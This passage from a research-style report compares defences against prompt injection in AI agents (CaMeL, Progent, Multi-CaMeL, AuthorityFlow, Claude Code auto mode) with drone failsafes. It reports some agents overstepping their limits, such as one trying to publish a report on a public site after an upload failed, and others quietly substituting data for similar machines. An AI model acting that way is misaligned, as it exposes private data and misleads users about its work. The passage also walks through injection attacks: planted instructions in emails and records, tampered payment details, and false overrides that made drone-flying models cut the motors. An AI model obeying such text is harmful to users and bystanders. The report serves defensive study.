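2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each tool's result under a name such as "email", so the plan can use the result without the planning model seeing it.
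3. If the task requires understanding some text, the program passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores as well.
4. The interpreter labels each stored value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's inputs against security rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

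Because the planning model never reads untrusted text, that text cannot add an action to the plan. It can still affect which part of the plan the interpreter follows. Suppose the plan forwards complaints to a manager and files all other emails. A stranger can get an email to the manager by making it sound like a complaint, but can't make the agent send it anywhere else.

### Sending a file to an address found in an email

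Suppose a recruiter asks her assistant to send the shortlist of candidates to the address that Dana, a hiring manager, gives in her latest email. CaMeL's planning model writes a program with four steps:

email = Dana's latest email

address = the reading model's answer to "What address does Dana give?"

file = the shortlist

send file to address

Dana's email forwards a message from a stranger, who has hidden an instruction in it to send him every applicant's details. The planning model never receives this instruction. The reading model does and may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything. The program contains no step that sends applicants' details, so the attack fails.

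Suppose instead that the stranger's message only claims that Dana has a new address, but gives his own address instead of hers. If the reading model returns that address, the program runs as written, and its last step would send him the shortlist. Separating planning from reading does not prevent this, because the plan has not changed.

The labels can prevent this because they record that the address came from the text of an email and that only the recruiting team may read the shortlist. Under a rule that private files may go only to people already entitled to read them, the interpreter would block the call or require the recruiter's approval first. The same rule would stop the file even if Dana really had a new address, and the recruiter would then have to check the address herself.

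*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a way to ask less often. The system generally accepts a destination if the user named it or a tool returned it in a separate field, such as an email's sender, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in free text. The agent could therefore send the shortlist to the address Dana wrote from, but not to one that appeared only in the body of her email. A second model can overrule some refusals, but not if the destination was in text that the software had already removed as a likely injection. Without that restriction, the second model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

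In Lim and colleagues' main test, with three models and four sets of tasks, a standard planted instruction never got a model to send anything to the attacker. The sender field is weaker evidence if the attacker sends the email himself, because the field then contains his own address.

### Progent's permissions for each task

Progent, from Shi and colleagues, lets a single model read everything and choose its steps as it goes, while software checks each tool call against a list of rules for the current task. A rule names a tool and can restrict its inputs, for example by allowing Slack messages only to one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

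A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. By then its reading may include planted text, so Progent compares the proposed rules with the current ones:

calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the current rules

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the condition holds, the new rules are at least as strict and take effect at once. If the new rules allow even one additional call, they need approval. A logic solver compares the rules, so persuasive wording cannot affect the result.

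Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval for more tools. Once it has found the account name, the rules automatically narrow to allow messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that writes the rules, sending email would require a new permission, which whoever approves additions can refuse.

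With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The test automatically approved every addition to the rules, to imitate a careless user, so the result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules rather than how much the approval step helped. When a person reviewed the rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

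An organisation can also set permanent rules that the rules for an individual task cannot override. The permanent rules are the closest equivalent to a geofence, while the task rules are more like a flight plan.

Progent's main practical advantage over CaMeL is that developers can put it between an existing agent and its tools, whereas they have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL. But Progent does not track where a call's inputs came from. If its rules let the recruiter's assistant send the shortlist to whatever address Dana's email gives, they also let the assistant send it to the stranger.

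### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also limit an agent before it receives any task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The recruiting assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' CVs, has access to a mailbox and sends invitations. To follow the rule, its developer could let it read only material from trusted people, which would make it useless for scoring applications. He could cut off its access to the mailbox and other private data. Or he could let it draft invitations but require the recruiter to approve each one, which is probably the best choice for this job.

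The rule is easy to apply because it needs no estimate of how often attacks succeed, but it is crude. A hijacked agent with no access to private data can still send spam, and one that cannot act can still give its user a false answer. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to narrow permissions and warns that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. It also accepts that the rule is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

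### Testing Progent with an attacker who adapts

The twelve defences that failed against adaptive attacks had also done well on fixed ones, so Progent's score on AgentDojo is not enough to show that it is secure. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, tested it with an attack they wrote by hand. The attack tried to make the harmful action look like a necessary and already authorised part of the task, so that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

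| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was less successful overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording may have persuaded the agent less often. If so, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. The office tasks also lower all three averages, but they don't test Progent, because the agent ignored the planted instructions in them even when it had no defence. Without those tasks, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

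The test was small, with eight user tasks from each set and a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. This model is weak by current standards, and a stronger one might write better rules or follow planted instructions more competently. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against the model's internals, or attacks that used only actions the rules allowed. LaunchSafe builds security tools of this type, so it has an interest in the approach.

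Ma and colleagues used an automated attacker to optimise planted text against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack they tried and 52.4% for their own attack with no defence. Lim and colleagues found that at least one standard attack got past Progent in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task set. Some attacks still get past Progent, but adaptive ones have gained far less against it than against most of the twelve earlier defences.

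In LaunchSafe's test, under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so these drawbacks may come largely from asking a small model to write the rules.

### Several agents working together

CaMeL protects one agent, but many systems have a coordinating agent that gives work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator had the records summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent,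 which handled messages.

The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model followed the planted instruction and added a step that sent the data to the outside address. The coordinator had labeled the records as untrusted, but that label was lost when it passed them on.

Multi-CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues introduced in October 2026, splits each request between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other part holds data, which the receiving agent can use but its planning model cannot read. Phone companies used much the same fix when they took control signals off the voice line.

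The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. The true success rate of these attacks against Multi-CaMeL could still be as high as about 0.4% for each model. The attacks came from a fixed list. Without any defence, 36.1% of them succeeded on GPT-4.1 and none on GPT-5.5.

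On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. The reductions were smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 13.4 points and 0.85 points.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. When a record is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinator's program, written in advance, did not detect the substitution and used the wrong data.

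These tests ran without any rules on where data could go. They measured whether planted text could add new actions, not whether it could send a permitted message to the wrong person. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also holds only when the interpreter tracks labels correctly, and a known flaw can make it lose track of a label when untrusted text affects a value only by determining which of two program branches runs.

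### The right action with the wrong details

An attacker who can't add an action may still be able to alter one the user requested. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* with 144 cases based on AgentDojo. In each case, the agent called the tool its user intended, but an attacker had planted information to change a detail such as a payment's recipient. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 93.1% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% on GPT-4o.

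As in satellite spoofing, the machine is still doing its real task. Defences that look for unexpected actions do poorly because every action is expected. The results on Qwen3.6-27B were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL with data rules | 0.7% | 43.8% |

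Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, starts by working out which sources may settle which facts for the task. For a bank transfer, the saved record of the payee may determine the account number, but a note attached to an old transaction may not. AuthorityFlow fixes these decisions before it examines any proposed call, so planted text cannot change them afterwards. It then traces each important detail back to its source and checks whether the source supports the value and is allowed to determine it.

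Both checks were necessary. Removing the check on whether a source was entitled to determine a value raised the attack success rate from 9.0% to 62.5%, and removing the check on whether the source supported the value raised it to 28.5%. However, a language model performs these checks, and Wang and colleagues leave its resistance to more sophisticated deception for future work.

CaMeL let only one of the 144 attacks succeed, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks when nobody was attacking. An office that handles large payments might accept that tradeoff, but most other users would probably turn CaMeL off.

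Blocking an attack can also leave the user's task unfinished. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.1% of its tasks, because it often stopped at the blocked call. Adding a step that looked for a legitimate value and checked it again raised the completion rate to 58.3%.

AuthorityFlow needs a trustworthy source for each detail. It could have stopped a false account number in an electricity invoice by comparing the number with the saved payee. It would have had more trouble with the fake $99 invoice described earlier, because the amount of a bill normally comes from the bill itself.

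### Loose rules and tasks that resist planning

Like the signed policies described earlier, Progent depends on correct and complete rules, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people easily make mistakes when writing these by hand. Having a model write them saves work but introduces other mistakes. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded against Progent, mostly because the attacker's tool had a name and description so similar to a legitimate tool's that the rules allowed it. Shi and colleagues thought that even a person would struggle to tell such tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

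For some requests, almost no rules can be set in advance. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to her calendar, a planning model can prepare for an email that proposes a meeting and for one that doesn't. But if she asks it to do whatever a colleague's email says, the steps depend on the email, so CaMeL cannot plan them in advance, and Progent has to request new permissions after reading text an attacker may have altered. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but she may tire of the requests and start approving them all. Narisetty and colleagues consider such requests the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them an agent can carry out safely.

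Limits on actions, like signed orders, don't prevent misleading text in the agent's answers. Some information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers showed that an observer could infer private data from a program's behavior, such as whether it stopped with an error, even though no rule allowed the data out.

### Training the model and limiting its actions

The case for relying on training is that it has become effective and interferes less with the agent's work. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on the multi-agent benchmark without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could not have improved its score there and would have made the agent less flexible. Training also covers the summaries and open-ended requests that neither a monitor nor a signature check can cover.

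But that benchmark used fixed attacks, and a trained model's resistance can fail under repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against an adaptive attacker, who succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to a hundred. Newer models do better, but training still only makes a hijack less likely. If the monitor works, a rule that allows payments only to three named suppliers prevents payments to anyone else, however many times the attacker tries.

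A developer can use both, and Shi and colleagues measured the benefit. On AgentDojo, adding Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injections.

A model's training and Progent are not fully independent protections. Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that would have succeeded on GPT-4o, but about one in 15 on the two more resistant models. Attacks that get past a model's training may also be harder for Progent to stop, so multiplying the two failure rates would understate the risk that an attack gets past both. Even on the more resistant models, Progent stopped more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

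Stronger models also lose less performance under these limits. The two strongest models in the AssetOpsBench test lost about 14 percentage points under Multi-CaMeL, compared with an average of about 25 for all five models, probably because they wrote programs that covered more of what could go wrong.

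## Failing safe when commands are lost or in doubt

When a drone's control link goes silent, the drone usually hovers, returns home or lands. Each response is dangerous in some places, and returning home also goes wrong if the drone has a false position. An AI agent can stop more easily than an aircraft, but stopping halfway through a task may lead it to pay a bill twice later or leave a database split between two systems. The usual alternative is to ask a person, although users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests. An agent also lacks the drone's clearest warning sign, a silent link, because text keeps arriving normally after a hijack.

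### From a silent link to a response

By default, ArduPilot's autopilot triggers a failsafe after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station, according to *GCS Failsafe*. Depending on the owner's settings, the drone then flies home, retraces its path home, lands where it is, brakes, or continues its stored mission. If no ground station has ever connected, the failsafe stays inactive.

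PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that for most failsafes the drone first holds its position for a set time, so that the operator can notice the problem and take over, and then carries out the configured action. PX4 ranks these actions by severity, from a warning, through holding, returning and landing, to stopping the motors and "flight termination", which shuts down the flight controllers and can release a parachute. If two failsafes call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one.

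A drone under manual control keeps following the last position of the pilot's sticks until the timeout ends and the failsafe starts. At 10 metres a second, it would travel another 50 metres during a five-second timeout. A very short timeout would avoid this but would also trigger the failsafe at every brief gap in reception.

When the link returns, an ArduPilot drone stays in its failsafe mode until the pilot selects another. This keeps a patchy link from repeatedly switching the drone between modes.

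### Place, battery and sensors

A ground vehicle that loses its link can usually just stop, and ArduPilot offers that option for rovers. A drone that stops in the air keeps using its battery. Landing at once is reasonable over an empty field but a poor choice over a lake or a motorway. Continuing the mission makes sense if the route passes behind a hill where the link always drops, but not if the operator was about to cancel the flight.

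How long a drone can wait depends on how far it has to fly back. PX4 can compare the two continuously and start a return when:

remaining flight time ≤ time needed to return and land + safety margin

At 10 metres a second, a drone three kilometres away needs five minutes to fly home. If landing takes a minute and the owner wants a minute to spare, it has to turn back with seven minutes of flight left. From 300 metres away, two and a half minutes would be enough. But PX4 needs an estimate of the remaining flight time to trigger this failsafe, and for many batteries it can calculate one only if the owner has entered the battery's capacity. Without an estimate, the failsafe never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive.

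The effect of losing the link also depends on the phase of flight. Air Force Special Operations Command describes an accident in which an MQ-9 Reaper lost its link during take-off, while its pilot was correcting a drift to the left. Because the aircraft had passed 50 knots, its software continued the take-off without the pilot. With nobody correcting the drift, the Reaper left the runway, hit a sign and burned. In another accident, reported by the U.S. Air Force, a Reaper lost its link three seconds after touching down and entered a routine for losing the link at high speed. That accident cost $21.5 million.

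Air traffic controllers also have to deal with whatever a drone does after losing its link. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired controllers manage a simulated sector of busy Californian airspace. When the drone lost its link, it turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or kept to its planned course. Which of these it did made no statistically significant difference to safety, delays or the controllers' workload. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers had told them beforehand that drones may return or continue. Real procedures vary between aircraft and missions, so a controller may not know which to expect.

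### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if contact was lost, but it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-west into restricted airspace around Washington. It was then about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Its operators switched to a second ground station, regained control and sent it to land at a nearby airfield.

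The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft to deviate from its programmed procedures, FlightGlobal (2010) reported while the investigation was in its final stages. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, adds a likely mechanism. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, causing it to abandon the routine. The Navy's statement supports a software fault, but the timing of the command rests on the press accounts. Neither the statement nor the press accounts suggest an attack. The Navy restricted the aircraft's operations, updated its software and resumed flights on 10 October, according to FlightGlobal.

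If the press accounts are right, the lost-link routine failed during the changeover. A test that only switches off the radio could easily miss such a failure. The operators recovered the helicopter only because they had another way to reach it. The Register mentions an earlier case in which operators could not regain control of a Reaper that had failed to follow its safety procedures over Afghanistan, and a crewed fighter shot it down before it crossed the border.

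Drastic safeguards can also start by accident. Fox News reported that a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and started the helicopter's self-destruct sequence. The aircraft survived because the sequence required several more steps. Extra steps are worth the delay when a mistake is permanent. Flight termination is one example, since ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* says recovery is impossible once termination begins.

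### Returning to the wrong place

To return home, a drone has to know where home is and where it is now. If its computed position is 200 metres too far east, as in the earlier example, it will land 200 metres west of home. In Iran's unproven account, the RQ-170 was captured in the same way, when it lost its link to jamming and then returned to a false base.

According to *Radio Failsafe*, ArduPilot lands the drone instead of returning it home if the satellite position is unusable. But a good counterfeit signal looks usable, so the autopilot has to rely on the consistency scores described earlier. By default, it lands if any two of its scores for position, speed and compass stay above a threshold for one second during autonomous flight.

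The autopilot cannot reject satellite positions indefinitely, because its motion sensors drift. If the satellite position disagrees with the autopilot's estimate for long enough, usually about seven seconds, ArduPilot resets the estimate to the satellite position. Any later return flight then relies on that position, even if it is false.

PX4 can also compare two satellite receivers on the same drone and respond if their horizontal positions differ by more than 5 metres for two seconds. This is useful against a faulty receiver but probably less useful against spoofing, since receivers so close together are likely to pick up the same false signal.

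Landing relies less on knowing the drone's position than returning home does, so it is the better default when navigation is in doubt and the ground below is clear. If the pilot can see the drone, flying it back by hand may be better still. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* advises that this is often safer than pressing the return button during a satellite outage.

### An agent's choices

An agent has a wider choice of responses, most of which have a rough counterpart on a drone:

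| Agent's response | Nearest drone response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hover | The task is left half finished |
| Only read | Hover with the camera on | Reading can still expose private data |
| Undo recent actions | Return home | The record of the starting point may be wrong |
| Continue under tighter limits | Continue the mission | A hijacked agent can misuse what remains allowed |
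| Ask a person | Hand control to the pilot | The person may approve without reading |

Claude Code's "auto mode" combines several of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a separate classifier model reviews actions that could do damage. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask.

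File reads and text searches skip the classifier because they change nothing, but web requests still go through it. For an agent under suspicion, "read-only" should exclude web requests, because their URLs can leak private data.

Blocking one action is much less disruptive than stopping the whole task. In a case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do. But a hijacked agent may keep looking for another way to do what the attacker wants, so the software limits the number of repeated blocks.

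### Stopped halfway through a payment

The clerk's agent from the earlier example has to pay an $85 electricity bill and then mark it as paid in the company's accounts. An alarm stops the agent between the two steps. The electricity company has received the money, but the accounts still show the bill as unpaid, so the next agent to check them pays it again.

Restarting the agent from an earlier saved point, or checkpoint, can make this worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back by deleting later text, from the changes the agent has made in the world. If the software rolls back only the context, it deletes the agent's record of having paid.

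*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together, and carries over information from the abandoned attempt. Restoring both keeps the agent's files consistent with what it has read, but a checkpoint cannot restore the balance of a bank account. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may repeat after a restore. With such a record, the restarted agent could mark the bill as paid instead of sending another $85.

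Data migration has a similar problem. Suppose a librarian asks an agent to move 10,000 membership records to a new system, and the agent deletes each original right after copying it. If it stops after 6,000, neither system has the full list, and the loans desk will turn away some members whichever system it uses. The agent should instead copy everything, check the copy, switch the loans desk to the new system and delete the old records last. If it stops at any point before the deletion, at least one complete list remains.

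An agent needs safe stopping points, which the developer has to choose before the task begins. Letting an agent that may be compromised finish its current step is risky, because an attacker may have ordered that step. Software outside the model can finish or reverse the step instead, if the software has its own record of what the step was meant to do.

### What makes an action reversible

Reversing an action requires a saved copy of the earlier state and a way to restore it. It is also easier if nobody has acted on the change. An edit to a file with a saved history usually meets these conditions. Reversing a bank transfer may require the recipient's cooperation. If an agent emails a salary list to a stranger, deleting the sent message does not undo the disclosure.

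The software in *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed tool call, scores the call on how reversible it is, and rejects it if the score is too low. *Revisable by Design* scores a whole task from 0 to 1. This score depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts.

For tasks with several steps, *POLAR* describes systems that adapt the "saga", a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. Each action A has a compensating action C, and if the task fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

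completed: A₁, A₂, A₃

undo: C₃, C₂, C₁

If an agent has booked a room, invited the guests and paid a deposit, the software requests a refund, tells the guests that the event is cancelled and releases the room. The guests have still read the first invitation, so the repair is incomplete. One such system, SagaLLM, prepares these compensating actions when it plans the task. That timing also helps security, because the agent may not yet have read anything an attacker wrote.

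Few agents can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of rollback in only 27, including systems that can only correct their own memory. Reversing effects in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, was even rarer.

Software also needs a way to identify which tools are reversible. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's publisher label it as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* notes that the protocol's specification warns against relying on these labels unless they come from a trusted source. A fail-safe that allows only tools labeled read-only could let a destructive tool run if its label is wrong.

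### Human approval

If an agent can neither undo an action nor tell whether it is safe, it can ask its user first. Asking protects the user only if she reads the request. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they evidently do object when given something substantial to judge.

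A controlled experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the gap is very large. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, because a person who approves almost everything adds little as a second check.

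In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read or its explanations. This makes it hard for planted text to influence the classifier directly and stops the agent from arguing for a bad action, but it also means the classifier cannot always determine where the details of a tool call came from.

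In Anthropic's engineering tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to have the work's history erased. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

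The evidence on prompt injection is weaker. In tests Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, so the test could hardly show whether the classifier helped. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that auto mode with Claude Opus 5 scored 0.00% in that test, but that a security researcher's targeted attacks then succeeded in about 60 to 80% of runs. Those samples had only five runs each.

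In a few of the researcher's runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An automated approver can therefore obstruct a fail-safe as well as act as one. Commands that only stop a program the agent has started could have a separate route that the approver does not control, much as a drone pilot's kill switch works in any flight mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with the researcher that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access.

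Human approval would probably work better if agents asked for it less often. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and four of them are hard to reverse, its user could look closely at those four. Software would have to sort the calls correctly, and a dangerous call with the wrong label could go through without review. Even so, the user would be more likely to notice a strange payment among four requests than among 200.

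### Noticing that something is wrong

A silent link is an easy trigger for a failsafe because the autopilot only has to count the seconds without a signal. But some cheap radio receivers repeat the pilot's last command after losing the signal, and *Radio Failsafe* warns that the autopilot then cannot detect that the pilot has lost control.

A hijacked agent is in much the same position. Its user may still be connected, its tools working and its documents arriving, so a heartbeat would not help much. The user's software could renew the agent's permissions every few minutes and let them lapse if she disconnected, but this would only confirm that she was connected. It would not detect that the agent had started working for somebody else.

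The agent's trigger therefore has to come from a judgement about what it reads or does, and detectors sometimes get that judgement wrong. Counting blocked actions makes it more reliable. If each ordinary action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, three blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sequences of three, and reaching 20 in a session would take about 5,000 actions on average. Real errors cluster, however, because a classifier that misunderstands a task may block every attempt at it. A run of blocks is still a good reason to involve a person, but counting blocks will not catch a hijacked agent whose one harmful action gets past the classifier the first time.

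### When an attacker can set off the fail-safe

Jamming can set off a drone's failsafe, and Sharifi and colleagues cite real-world demonstrations in which modest interference did so on commercial drones. The owner's choice of failsafe response then determines what the attacker gains. A short hover uses some battery, while a landing may let the attacker take the drone.

Anyone who can send an agent suspicious text may be able to stop it in the same way. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the loss if a hijacked agent continues, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average when:

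p × H > S

If a hijack would cost the clerk's employer $500 and a stoppage costs $5 of staff time, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a real hijack is above 1%. But if a stranger can set off the alarm with an email, he controls how often the company pays the $5. A thousand suspicious emails would cost it $5,000, ten times the loss from one hijack. The company couldn't safely ignore the alarms, because he could hide a real attack among them.

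The company can reduce S instead. If the software sets aside the suspicious email and lets the agent pay the other bills, each false alarm costs a few cents, and a person can review the rejected messages later. PX4's initial hold similarly lets a drone resume its mission after some brief faults without first turning for home.

A stranger can set off an alarm based on incoming text just by sending the text. Setting off an alarm based on blocked payments is much harder with a well-trained model, because the stranger has to get the agent to attempt a payment. A blocked payment is therefore a better reason to stop the whole task, although by then the agent may have been following the wrong instructions for a while.

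## Language models that fly drones

An attacker can hijack a drone flown by a language model through the text the model reads, as well as through the radio and the satellite receiver. DroneServer, a 2026 system from the University of California, Irvine, therefore checks every command from the model before passing it on. In simulation, its limits on altitude, speed and area held, but some models given a false override completed the confirmation step and cut the motors. Such checks do little to protect against false observations. In a separate study, printed signs led a vision model to choose a crowded rooftop for an emergency landing in about 71% of trials.

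### The model as an untrusted commander

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a bridge between the Model Context Protocol and MAVLink. It offers a drone's functions to a model as 98 tools. The server checks each tool call the model requests and, if the call passes, sends the matching command to an ArduPilot or PX4 autopilot. The autopilot stabilises the aircraft hundreds of times a second without the model's help, so the drone can hover safely for the seconds the model may need to produce its next call.

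Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an "untrusted commander". It may give orders, but the server handles each one as if it could be a mistake or the result of a prompt injection. Message signing works differently, because the autopilot trusts the sender of any correctly signed command.

They also put the server, the simulators and the drone links on an encrypted private network, and scans from outside then found no open ports. Before that, anyone on the internet could have commanded their PX4 simulator. They found that their firewall did not cover ports opened by Docker, a common tool for packaging software, so a machine that looked closed could still be reached.

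### One command through the checks

Suppose an operator asks for a flight to a point 60 metres north, at a height of 20 metres. The model calls the tool for flying to a location, and DroneServer handles the call in this order:

1. It checks the credentials of the program that connects the model to the server.
2. It checks the drone's state. If its data are missing or out of date, it refuses commands that start or extend a flight but still lets the drone hold, land or return.
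3. It assigns the call a risk tier. Flying to a point is normal, while cutting the motors is critical. Some calls become critical in certain circumstances, such as disarming a drone in the air.
4. It checks that the program has permission for this kind of call. A program with access only to flight data can watch a mission but not command it.
5. It checks that calls are not arriving too fast.
6. If the call is critical, it returns a single-use code and a plain statement of the consequences. The model must repeat the call with the code within a short time. The flight north skips this step.
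7. It compares the altitude, speed and coordinates with fixed limits.
8. It compares the destination with its own geofence.
9. It checks that the command suits the drone's situation, since some commands are safe only on the ground and others only in the air.
10. It sends the MAVLink command.
11. It records the call and the decision in a log, which also covers refused calls.

If a call fails a check, the server returns an error stating which rule the call broke and how to fix it. If the checking software fails, the server rejects the call. Emergency landings and returns are exempt from confirmation codes and rate limits, so neither can delay them.

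The server has its own geofence because the autopilot's may be switched off without anyone noticing. But a check can contain the same mistake as the command it examines. Height above sea level and height above the launch point are easy to confuse, and on five occasions confusing them in DroneServer's code turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground.

Valid credentials do not show what prompted a call, so the later checks have to stop any harmful call that a planted instruction causes.

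### Tests of the checks

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 cases in which a hostile or confused commander tried to misuse the server, for example by sending forged or expired codes or destinations outside the fence. They specified the correct outcome of each case beforehand, and the server produced that outcome in all 29. They included four cases in which the server should allow the command, because a server that refused everything would pass a test made only of attacks.

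They acknowledge that this result is limited because they wrote both the server and the tests, six of the cases check that known faults have not returned, and the drone was simulated. No outsider tried to break in. The score shows that the server worked as designed in every situation its designers thought to test.

In a second test, models received an instruction to fly 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted area. Eleven model configurations each ran the test five times on each of two simulated autopilots, and no aircraft left the area in any of the 110 trials. The model declined to send the command in 48 trials, and the geofence blocked the flight in the other 62. This is strong evidence that the geofence works against an obvious violation, but little evidence about how it handles subtler ones near the boundary.

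The server also refused some destinations that came from outside sources. In another set of simulated flights, models had to look up the nearest hospital on Google Maps and fly there. The server rejected every hospital outside the fence, and the models completed 37 of 51 trips.

The drones remained usable with the security checks in place. On six ordinary tasks, such as flying a square or returning to the launch point, eight of the eleven configurations succeeded at least 90% of the time on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. The checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible compared with the median of 211 milliseconds for a complete tool call on ArduPilot.

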